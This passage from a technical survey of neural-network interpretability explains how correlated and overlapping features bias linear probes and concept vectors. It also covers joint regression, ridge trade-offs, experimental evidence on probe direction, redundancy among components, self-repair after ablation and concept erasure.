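Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings with 64 channels. Each of the 100 datasets had 1,000 samples and was 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% noise. The weights of an unregularised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern, whereas the recovered patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. The recovered patterns also varied less between datasets than the weights did. But the disturbance was independent of the class label, so the simulation tested overlap without co-firing.

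With co-firing, the formula brings the confound back. Substituting the least-squares weights gives

a ∝ Cov(x) Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, c₁) = Cov(x, c₁) ∝ Δ

Converting a least-squares probe into a pattern multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which cancels the inverse covariance in the probe and leaves exactly the difference-in-means direction, d₁ + δd₂. In the first row of the table, with a noise variance of 0.01, the conversion increases the probe's angle from d₁ from 2 degrees to 31. For independent features with an overlap of 0.5, it reduces the angle from 29 degrees to zero.

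Haufe and colleagues derive the same equivalence and note that it does not hold exactly for regularised or logistic probes. The difference can be large. If regularisation has already turned the filter into the difference-in-means direction, the formula multiplies it by the covariance again, which increases the error from 31 to 41 degrees in the correlated, orthogonal example with noise variance 0.01. The formula is therefore suitable for filters, but not for a direction that is already a difference of means.

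Haufe and colleagues accept that no method they discuss can separate correlated brain processes. They still consider the patterns interpretable, because a channel that reflects a correlated process is statistically related to the label. Such patterns can show which components contain information about French, but they do not identify the vector that the network adds for French, which requires separating French from accented letters.

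### Regressing the activations on all the labels

If the researcher also has labels for accented letters, a different regression recovers d₁ under both correlation and overlap. It predicts the activation from the labels, as an encoding probe does, and includes both labels at once:

x = b + c₁β₁ + c₂β₂ + error

Each β is a vector with as many entries as the activation. Comparing the four groups of texts defined by the two labels shows why β₁ equals d₁. Among texts without accented letters, the average French activation minus the average for other languages is d₁. Among texts with accented letters, the difference is also d₁, because both averages include d₂ and it cancels. The group sizes affect only the precision of the comparison.

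With any number of labelled features, the matrix of least-squares coefficients is Cov(x, c) Cov(c)⁻¹. If the mixture model holds and the noise is independent of the features, Cov(x, c) equals D Cov(c), so the coefficient matrix is D. This is true for any angles between the columns of D and any correlations between the features, as long as no label is an exact linear combination of the others.

In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each label has variance 0.25 and their covariance is 0.15. The activation's covariance with the French label is 0.25d₁ + 0.15d₂, and its covariance with the accent label is 0.15d₁ + 0.25d₂. The regression multiplies these by 6.25 and −3.75 and adds the results, which cancels the d₂ terms and leaves exactly d₁. In the independent case with an overlap of 0.5, the label covariance is zero, so the joint regression and the difference in means both give exactly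 d₁.

Leaving out the accent label brings the bias back. A regression on the French label alone has the coefficient Cov(x, c₁)/Var(c₁), which is d₁ + δd₂. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the coefficient of a predictor includes some of the effect of any missing predictor that correlates with it. The difference in means is therefore the joint regression with every other feature left out.

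For a language model, the list of labels is never complete, and adding a label can increase the bias from features that are still unlabeled. Suppose French, accented letters and recipes are each present half the time, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃. French correlates at 0.6 with accented letters and at 0.4 with recipes, while accented letters and recipes are independent. A regression on French alone gives d₁ + 0.6d₂ + 0.4d₃. Adding the accent label removes d₂ but raises the weight of d₃ from 0.4 to 0.4/(1 − 0.6²), or 0.625. If the three directions are orthogonal, the angle between the estimate and d₁ falls only from 36 to 32 degrees. The extra label helps much more when the missing feature correlates with French only through accented letters, because its weight then falls to zero.

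Label errors also leave some of the bias. If 10% of the accent labels in the original example are wrong at random, the joint regression still gives d₁ + 0.28d₂, which has nearly half of the original bias and points 16 degrees away from d₁. The method also assumes that features add. If the network adds a separate direction for accented French text, the regression needs a term for the combination, and "the French direction" then depends on whether accents are present.

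### Variance inflation

Removing the bias in this way reduces precision, because only texts on which the two features' labels differ can be used to separate the features. If two features are each present in half of the texts and correlate at 0.9, their labels differ in 5% of texts. At a correlation of 0.99, they differ in 0.5%, or 50 out of 10,000.

The variance inflation factor measures this cost:

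VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

With N texts, each coordinate of the estimated direction has variance s²/(N Var(c₁)) times 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in the French label that the other labels explain. For two labels, R² is the square of their correlation, so the factor 1/(1 − R²) is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. The researcher then needs 5.3 or 50 times as many texts to match the precision available with uncorrelated labels.

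Activations have many dimensions, and the errors in all of them add up. With 4,000 dimensions, a noise variance of 0.01 in each, and 10,000 texts, noise puts the estimated French direction about 7 degrees from the true one if the labels are uncorrelated. The error grows to 16 degrees at a correlation of 0.9 and 42 degrees at 0.99. For orthogonal features, omitting the accent label would cause a bias of 42 degrees at 0.9 and 45 degrees at 0.99. Joint regression is therefore clearly better at 0.9, but hardly better at 0.99 with this much data. More data reduces its error, to 16 degrees at 0.99 with 100,000 texts, but doesn't reduce the bias from omitting the accent label.

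Collecting texts on which the two labels differ is more efficient than collecting more texts with the same mix of labels. Balancing the four groups, so that half of French texts and half of other texts contain accented letters, lowers the variance inflation factor to 1. The plain difference in means is then also free of bias from accented letters, though other features may still bias it.

### What ridge regularisation trades

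Probes have a similar problem with the coordinates of the activation, which are often strongly correlated, and exact duplicates leave the least-squares weights without a unique solution. The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. The weights become

w = (Cov(x) + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, c₁)

In the two-feature model, the noise contributes s²I to the covariance, so adding λI changes the direction in the same way as increasing the noise variance by λ. In the earlier formula, s² + λ replaces s². For example, a probe with noise variance 0.01 and λ = 0.24 has the direction in the last column of the table. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* studies this family of directions, which runs from the probe direction at small λ to the mean-difference direction at large λ.

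Ridge therefore reduces the bias from overlap but increases the bias from correlation. Raising λ from 0 to 0.24 increases the error from 2 to 20 degrees for correlated orthogonal features, but reduces it from 29 to 14 degrees for independent features with an overlap of 0.5. The second result fits the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, where the disturbance was independent of the label and a ridge penalty raised the correlation between weights and true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76. They still warn that regularisation does not make a filter interpretable, since a simple or sparse filter can correspond to a complicated pattern.

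Some regularisation is still necessary when data are limited. Least squares divides by variance, so a chance correlation with the label receives more weight in a direction where the activations hardly vary. If one direction has a hundredth of the standard deviation of another, its typical chance weight is a hundred times as large. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that unregularised probes concentrated their weight on such directions. These directions covaried with the target no more than sampling error would explain, and the covariance did not recur in a separate set of prompts. Intervening along them also did not change the network's output as intervening along a direction the network used would. The paper claims only that an unregularised probe should not be expected to find the directions the network uses, not that a regularised probe finds them.

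Adding a ridge penalty to the joint regression on labels also reduces variance but introduces bias. When the two labels have a correlation of 0.9, a penalty equal to a tenth of each label's variance cuts the variance of the estimate by 72%, but changes the expected coefficient from d₁ to 0.73d₁ + 0.23d₂. If the features are orthogonal, the new direction is 17 degrees away from d₁. With a very large penalty, the coefficient again points along the difference in means.

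Researchers usually choose λ by accuracy on held-out data, which is the right criterion for prediction. With plenty of data, this gives a λ near zero, because the unregularised weights are the best linear predictor. In the last row of the table, where the noise variance is 0.01, a λ near zero leaves the probe 26 degrees from d₁, whereas λ = 0.12 would align it almost exactly with d₁. Calculating that value requires the correlation and the overlap, and researchers cannot know the overlap unless they already have estimates of both directions.

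## What experiments with correlated concepts show about probes

Researchers can test these predictions by controlling which concepts occur together, or by using cases where they know the correct direction in advance. In such experiments, probes work well under moderate correlation but fail when two concepts almost always occur together. Even accurate probes often have the wrong direction, and whether the direction is right depends more on the choice of training data than on the choice of probe.

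### Setting the correlation between two concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. To make two values correlate, the researchers added sentences containing both. They did this mainly for science and positive sentiment, at correlations from 0 to 1. They then trained logistic probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

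The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations, so a latent that responded only to science would not appear to detect positive sentiment. It would appear to do so if the test set had the same correlation of 0.9 as the training set.

The researchers scored recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which here compares activations with labels and does not compare directions. For each concept value, such as past tense, they chose the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label on the training data. They then measured the correlation ρ on the test data and averaged the results:

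MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(fⱼ, zⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the activation of the chosen latent (or, for a probe, its raw output), zⱼ is the label, and n is the number of concepts. For a concept with several values, the researchers averaged over the values first. A perfect score is 1, but a latent that merges two concepts can also score fairly high. For example, a latent that adds two independent concepts of equal variance would correlate at 0.71 with each.

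The probes' scores stayed steady up to a training correlation of 0.5, then declined, with the sharp drop starting at a correlation of 0.9. The probes outscored all the autoencoders up to that point. A second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, gave similar results. The steady scores at lower correlations fit the two-feature model, where a correlation of 0.6 tilted the regression direction by only 2 degrees when noise was low.

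Balancing the labels did not prevent the decline. The researchers gave each probe equal numbers of positive and negative training examples by randomly discarding examples from the larger class. This doesn't change how often positive sentiment occurs among science sentences or among other sentences, so the two concepts remain correlated.

Among the autoencoders, TopK and a variant trained on differences between activations scored best. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well, except on past tense, where they did much better. The simple ReLU autoencoders did worse, but they were hardly sparse, with roughly half of their latents active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% or less for TopK.

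### One concept spread over several latents

A low MCC can mean that each latent mixes several concepts, or that each concept is spread over several latents. Mueller and colleagues distinguished these cases by training classifiers to predict the concepts from the latents and measuring how much each latent contributed. They calculated two scores from these contributions:

- disentanglement, which is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept;
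- completeness, which is high if a single latent is enough to predict each concept.

Disentanglement was high for all the autoencoders, which means that most latents carried information about one concept. Completeness was low because the information about each concept was spread across several latents.

To find out how many latents are needed to capture a concept, the researchers trained k-sparse probes, which can use only k latents. For most of the autoencoders, accuracy began to level off at about ten latents, where the sparse probe recovered most of the performance of a probe on the full activation. For ReLU autoencoders, accuracy was still rising at 50 latents. Ten is a large number for concepts as simple as tense, so a researcher who inspects only the best latent misses part of the concept.

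For sparse probes with very few components, choosing the components with the largest weights in a logistic probe worked better than choosing those whose average activation differed most between the classes. The second method overtook the first between five and ten components.

### Disentangled latents that steer several concepts

High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent will affect only its own concept. To test this, the researchers set the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest training activation. They then used final-layer probes trained on uncorrelated data to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

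Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts, ignoring signs. A score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as the side effects combined. The table gives the average scores at two training correlations.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
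| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Since they are spread over seven to nine other values, each averages about half the size of the intended effect. Some individual latents were much more selective, with scores above 1.

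Correlation in the autoencoder's training data does not explain these side effects, since selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. Interactions between latents do not explain them either, because the effect of steering two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects may occur because later layers use the same direction for several concepts, or because five times the maximum activation is so unusual that it disturbs the model more generally. The tests steered latents, so they do not show whether steering along the probes' directions would have been more selective.

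Choosing latents by their estimated influence on the output, rather than their correlation with the label, produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity. A researcher who wants to steer one concept therefore has to measure the effects on other concepts directly.

### Accurate probes that rely on the background

Photographs contain natural correlations, such as cars appearing with roads and horses with grass. *Probing the Probes* tested how much these correlations affect probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Each probe was trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

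Every probe classified its training images perfectly, which is expected because each activation had far more dimensions than there were images. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 100 points, even if their labels are random. Many different directions separate them, and the optimisation method determines which one the probe learns. The probes' average accuracy on new images was 81%.

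The researchers then trained probes without any examples of the object. For each object, they collected 50 images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without it. The second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy. Their average cosine similarity to the first probes was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects from the same kind of room.

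The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations, but how they chose the images explains part of it. The false positives all scored high on the first probe, so they differed from other images along its direction, regardless of what that direction represented. Even a perfectly aligned probe makes some mistakes because of noise, and a second probe trained on those mistakes would partly recover the correct direction.

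For more direct evidence, the researchers cut out the objects, placed them on random backgrounds, and measured accuracy again. They also calculated the share of positive evidence for each object that came from the area it occupied, and the average cosine similarity between probes for different objects. High similarity between probes for unrelated objects suggests that the probes share something else, such as scenery.

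| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Evidence from the object's area | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 83% | 55% | 16% | 0.09 |
| Difference-in-means | 80% | 54% | 14% | 0.21 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% | 23% | 0.34 |
| Logistic, position ignored | 85% | 57% | 19% | 0.07 |
| Outlines, position ignored | 73% | 61% | 23% | 0.06 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the logistic probes lost most of their advantage over chance when the background changed. Some of that loss may come from the artificial look of the edited images. But probes trained on object outlines, which learned to mark where the object was instead of only whether it was present, lost much less on the same images. This suggests that background was the main cause. Giving a feature the same weight at every position also helped, probably because it left fewer ways to fit accidental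 patterns. Maps of the evidence showed that many "building" probes relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

A fourth measure, robustness to changes in the image, is harder to interpret. It is 1 minus the share of the activation's change that lies along the probe's direction. All the probes scored at least 0.90 for background changes, but even an arbitrary direction would score close to 1, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

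### Comparing concept vectors with a known direction

In research on image networks, a direction estimated from examples with and without a concept is called a concept activation vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds, the weight vector of a linear classifier and a "pattern-based" vector, which is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

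They edited images and used the resulting change in a network's activations as the true direction. The edits added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the body parts of computer-generated birds. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the classifier weights did, although the classifiers separated the images better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates the same divergence, which grows as the noise within each group becomes more correlated.

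Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to retrain networks that had learned to associate timestamps with skin cancer, by penalising sensitivity along the estimated timestamp direction. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, accuracy on images that all had timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based vector and to 59% with the vector from a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector and to 82% with the classifier's. For the brightened X-rays, accuracy in this network was higher with the classifier's vector (73%) than with the pattern-based one (67%). They suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction.

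These results seem to conflict with the table above, where difference-in-means probes did slightly worse than logistic ones on random backgrounds. The two experiments probably test different errors. An edit that researchers add has little connection with the rest of the picture, so the main source of error is overlap, which tilts the classifier. In ordinary photographs, objects and backgrounds are correlated, which tilts the difference in means. In *Probing the Probes*, more data did not correct that tilt. As the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class, the accuracy of logistic probes kept rising, while that of difference-in-means probes did not.

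### Forcing concept vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, addressed co-occurrence by estimating many concept vectors together and penalising similarity between them:

loss = pattern loss + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so if they have length 1, CCᵀ contains all their cosine similarities. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are orthogonal, and α sets its strength. The researchers tested the method on photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, such as "beard" and "necktie". They also used generated images of birds in which each type of beak appeared with a matching tail 70% of the time.

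Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors became almost orthogonal, and their ability to rank images with a concept above images without it fell only slightly on average. Individual concepts changed more, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect and "young" becoming harder. The researchers used this ranking ability to judge whether a vector had the correct direction, but it is weak evidence because an accurate probe can point the wrong way.

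Their steering tests are more informative. When they added the original "necktie" vector in an image generator, some faces also gained moustaches and glasses, whereas the orthogonal vector added mainly the necktie.

In another test, the researchers put timestamps on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also placed a white box on half of the pictures with timestamps and on 10% of those without. The difference in means for the timestamp therefore includes 0.4 times the box direction, and probably part of the direction for blond hair. Removing this vector from the activations made the network much less accurate on clean pictures. When they removed the orthogonal version instead, the network performed well on pictures with and without timestamps.

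The penalty can correct the directions only if the true ones are orthogonal. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions d₁ and d₂, correlate at 0.6, and are each present half the time. Their difference-in-means vectors, d₁ + 0.6d₂ and d₂ + 0.6d₁, have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Rotating both vectors apart by the same angle until they are orthogonal recovers the directions d₁ and d₂ exactly. The standard Gram–Schmidt procedure fixes the first vector and changes only the second, which leaves both 31 degrees off.

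If the features are independent but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the difference-in-means vectors are already correct, and making them orthogonal moves each one 15 degrees away from its true direction. Similar vectors alone do not show whether the features are correlated or their directions overlap, and both can be true because networks can give co-occurring features overlapping directions.

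### Changing the data after training

A probe that relies on a correlated feature should do worse on data where that correlation is different. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes that detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles.

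They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over four language models, probes trained on the textbook style scored 0.775 on new questions in that style. Changing the data lowered the score by different amounts:

- 0.03 for medical specialties absent from training;
- 0.10 for the other three writing styles;
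- 0.12 for questions from MMLU, a general exam collection;
- 0.21 for questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exams.

Every question had both a right and a wrong answer in each style, so style did not predict correctness. The second result therefore measures how well the probes work on unfamiliar writing and does not show what happens when a misleading correlation disappears or reverses.

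The fall on MedMCQA may be a case of that kind. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of the training exam barely changed the score (0.559 compared with 0.561). The effects of topic and style together were also too small to explain the fall. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the exam's wrong answers were written. If they are right, the probes had partly learned what wrong answers look like in one exam. They did not test this explanation directly.

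A probe can also transfer to new data without detecting the same feature as a probe trained on that data. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from real ones in posts from Twitter and Reddit. Probes trained on one site scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. But when the researchers used both probes to rank the same posts by how rhetorical their questions were, the top entries in the two rankings often overlapped by less than a fifth of their combined total. Some probes responded to the stance of a whole argument, while others responded to the wording of a single question. The label "rhetorical question" may therefore cover several features that occur together to different degrees on different sites.

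### Which training data help

The best remedy for a known correlate, such as accented letters in French text, is to make all four combinations of the two labels equally common. Balancing only one label, for example by using equal numbers of French and other texts, is not enough, as the experiment with science and positive sentiment showed.

Researchers can balance two correlated labels by discarding data, but if the correlation is strong, they have to discard most of it. In a set of 10,000 texts where half are French, half contain accents, and the correlation between the two labels is 0.9, only 250 texts are French without accents and only 250 have accents without being French. Balancing the four combinations of labels therefore leaves 1,000 texts. Joint regression on both labels uses all 10,000 and is as precise as using about 1,900 balanced texts, provided that the effects of the two features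 add.

Researchers can balance the data only if they know the correlate and label it. When they don't know the correlate, varied data can still help, though the gain may be small. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on an equal mix of the four writing styles, which recovered 0.06 of the 0.10 lost on unfamiliar styles and lowered scores on textbook questions by at most 0.03. But the mixed probe averaged 0.729 over all four styles, almost the same as the 0.728 of a probe trained only on the patient style.

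Counterfactual pairs can remove the influence of correlates that nobody has labelled. Each pair is two versions of the same input that differ only in the concept, like the edited photographs of skin. Every feature that the edit does not change has the same coefficient in both versions, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. Under the mixture model, the average difference is the feature direction, however strongly the concept correlates with other features in ordinary data.

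An edit meant to change one concept can also change a feature correlated with it. Translating a French text into English changes the language but also removes the accented letters, so the difference in activations contains both the language direction and the accent direction. Adding pairs in which the French version has no accents reduces this error. Other side effects are harder to notice, such as when a timestamp added to an image hides what was underneath.

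Other options are training on examples that an earlier probe got wrong, such as roads without cars, and training on edited images with random backgrounds. *Probing the Probes* recommends exploring both, but warns that an edit used in training can no longer serve as an independent test of the probe.

### Concepts that never vary apart

If two concepts, such as French text and accented letters, are always present or absent together in the training data, their labels are identical. A researcher who trains a probe for each concept is then training both on the same data, and nothing in that data can make one probe detect French and the other detect accented letters. Test data with the same perfect correlation will not reveal the problem, because each probe will be equally accurate for both concepts.

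The mixture model leads to the same conclusion for directions. If c₁ and c₂ always equal the same value c, then

c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ = c(d₁ + d₂)

and the activations depend only on the sum of the directions. Adding any vector to d₁ and subtracting it from d₂ leaves every activation unchanged. Requiring the directions to be orthogonal and of length 1 does not settle the matter either. With two dimensions, the pair is fixed except for which direction belongs to which concept, and with three or more there are infinitely many possible pairs. Separating the concepts takes outside information, such as an edit that changes only one of them or a reliable assumption about their directions. Mueller and colleagues note that even a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make separation possible in theory, although with so few the estimate would be very noisy.

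Their autoencoder trained on activation differences kept a steady MCC even at a nominal correlation of 1, which seems to contradict this. But a steady score does not prove that the autoencoder separated the concepts, since a latent that merges two concepts can still score about 0.7 for each. The concepts may also not have been perfectly correlated. The researchers say they sampled all three sentiments equally often outside the science domain. If they also did this at a nominal correlation of 1, the training data still contained positive sentences about other subjects.

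## Why selecting or removing one of several redundant components misleads

Redundancy means that several components represent the same concept. A probe can read the concept accurately, but selecting or removing one component at a time gives misleading results about where it is represented. Erasing the concept from the whole activation avoids this problem, but also removes part of anything correlated with it.

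### Ten copies of one signal

Suppose that ten components each carry the same signal, with variance 1, plus their own independent noise, with variance 0.1. Averaging k of them leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise variance to 0.1/k. The best linear prediction from k components therefore explains this share of the signal's variance:

R² = k/(k + 0.1)

One component explains 0.909 of the variance, nine explain 0.989 and ten explain 0.990. Removing any one of the ten and refitting the probe therefore loses only about 0.001. The ten separate losses add up to 0.011, but removing all ten components at once loses the whole 0.990.

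If the researcher replaces one component with its average and doesn't refit the probe, the loss is 0.011. This is ten times the loss after refitting, because the prediction also becomes too small. Even this larger loss suggests that each component hardly matters.

Ridge regression gives every copy the same weight, 1/(10.1 + λ), which is at most 0.099. Equal weights are correct here, but their small size is easy to misread as a sign that each component carries little of the signal. With a hundred copies, each weight would be about 0.01, although each component alone would still explain 0.909 of the signal.

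The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, tends to keep a few components and set the other weights to zero. If the copies were exact, every way of dividing a positive weight among them would have the same loss and penalty. With independent noise and unlimited data, the lasso would give all ten components equal weights, since they are interchangeable and there is only one best solution. In a finite sample, chance differences in the noise make some components fit better than others. Suppose that the loss is half the mean squared error plus λ times the penalty, and that one component's noise has a covariance of 0.05 with the signal while the others have none. This is roughly the largest covariance to expect among ten components in a sample of 100. For any λ from 0.65 to 1.05, the lasso then uses that component alone. Another sample would favour a different one, so the nine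 zero weights are not evidence that those components lack the signal.

### How redundant trained networks are

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured redundancy in BERT and XLNet, each with 9,984 neurons across 13 layers. They grouped neurons whose activations correlated, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained classifiers on the neurons that remained. They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without losing accuracy.

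Most of the discarded neurons were not near-copies. At the setting that gave these percentages, the method merged groups whose average absolute correlation was as low as 0.3. Two components in the ten-copies example correlate at 0.91. The remaining neurons were still enough for the tasks, which included part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis. The smallest sufficient set for a single task was often tiny. Ten BERT neurons kept 97% of the performance at detecting equivalent questions, while part-of-speech tagging took 290. Dalvi and colleagues also counted neurons irrelevant to a task as redundant, so these numbers do not measure duplication alone.

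*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for image networks, with neurons chosen at random. Linear probes trained on a random 20% of the neurons in ResNet50's last hidden layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The amount of redundancy depended on the task. Keeping 90% of the full accuracy required a tenth of the neurons for CIFAR10, but four-fifths for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower.

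Once k was large enough, a random set of k neurons did about as well as the first k principal components of the whole layer. This can happen if the useful information lies along relatively few directions that are spread over many neurons. In that case, no particular neuron contains the concept, even if few neurons are copies of each other.

Recent studies more often examine attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens, and find that redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined heads that push vision-language models towards prior knowledge when it conflicts with an image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those, ablating a single head was never enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. These figures do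 not show that the heads are duplicates, because many small, separate contributions produce the same pattern if an answer changes only when its margin falls below zero.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in middle layers were less similar to one another than heads in early and late layers. Redundancy also affects automated searches for circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour. In Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that searches on different inputs returned structurally different circuits that worked interchangeably. A published circuit may therefore be one of several that work equally well, like the component that the lasso happens to keep from a redundant group.

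### Self-repair

In a deep network, ablating a component changes the inputs to later components, which may make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it by comparing how much the ablation changes the component's direct effect on a token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) with how much it changes the final logit. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit without passing through later components. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

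In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual attention heads in several model families on general text. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

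The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the logit difference between the correct and competing names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When the name movers were ablated but the backups were held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups partly compensates for the ablation.

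Self-repair is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish animate from inanimate things, then searched for circuits again in what was left. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models, but a backup spread over many connections could still exist.

### What causes self-repair

An early explanation for why networks learn backups was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for them to form.

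Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation is partly mechanical. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the activation smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything that remains is amplified. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned that the figure was only a rough guide. Rescaling played a smaller role in two other studies. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the backup heads' ablation effects still grew about 80% as much. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the response they measured to rescaling. The three studies used different tasks and measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

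A second cause is that some components normally reduce the logit that an earlier component raises, and they stop doing so when the earlier one is ablated. If the earlier component adds 1 and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the earlier one removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 name circuit to two heads of this kind.

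Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general, and that no component switches on when another fails. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of each later component:

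E(λ) = own + γλ

Plotted against λ, the contribution of a component that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. A component that responds all the time gives a straight line, with a negative slope γ if it opposes the original signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two other values well.

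This supports their account for one task, and for components chosen because their outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". The name circuit partly fits it. Gong and colleagues describe the circuit's backups as dormant, but the backups already contribute 0.57 before the ablation, and they respond more strongly as more name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda propose a broader explanation, in which each layer reduces the remaining prediction error, so a later head does what an earlier one has not. They also mention evidence against this explanation, including types of head that do not appear to be repaired.

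A small change after ablation does not show that a component contributes little, partly because the size of the change can depend on which outcome is measured. In one test on Pythia-1B, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that ablating nine heads raised the prediction loss by only 0.05 but changed the correct token's logit by about 25 times as much. The paper attributes the difference to redundancy in later layers. A similar pattern would also appear if the ablation lowered the logits of competing tokens as well, because equal changes to all logits leave the probabilities, and therefore the loss, the same.

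### Erasing a concept from the whole activation

Concept erasure removes all the linear information about a concept, so the researcher doesn't have to choose among components. In iterative nullspace projection, one such method, the researcher trains a linear probe, projects the activations onto the space orthogonal to the probe's weights, and repeats this on the projected activations until no new probe does better than chance. A ridge probe gives the ten copies equal weights, so one projection subtracts their average from each copy and removes the entire signal.

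Overlapping features cause more trouble. Take the earlier case of French text and accented letters as independent features, each present in half of the texts, with an overlap of 0.5. Without noise, the first probe has weights d₁ − 0.5d₂. Projecting this direction out leaves

(0.5c₁ + c₂) d₂

so French is still partly readable, and a second probe with a suitable threshold identifies it with 75% accuracy. The second projection deletes d₂, and with it all information about accented letters, although these had nothing to do with French.

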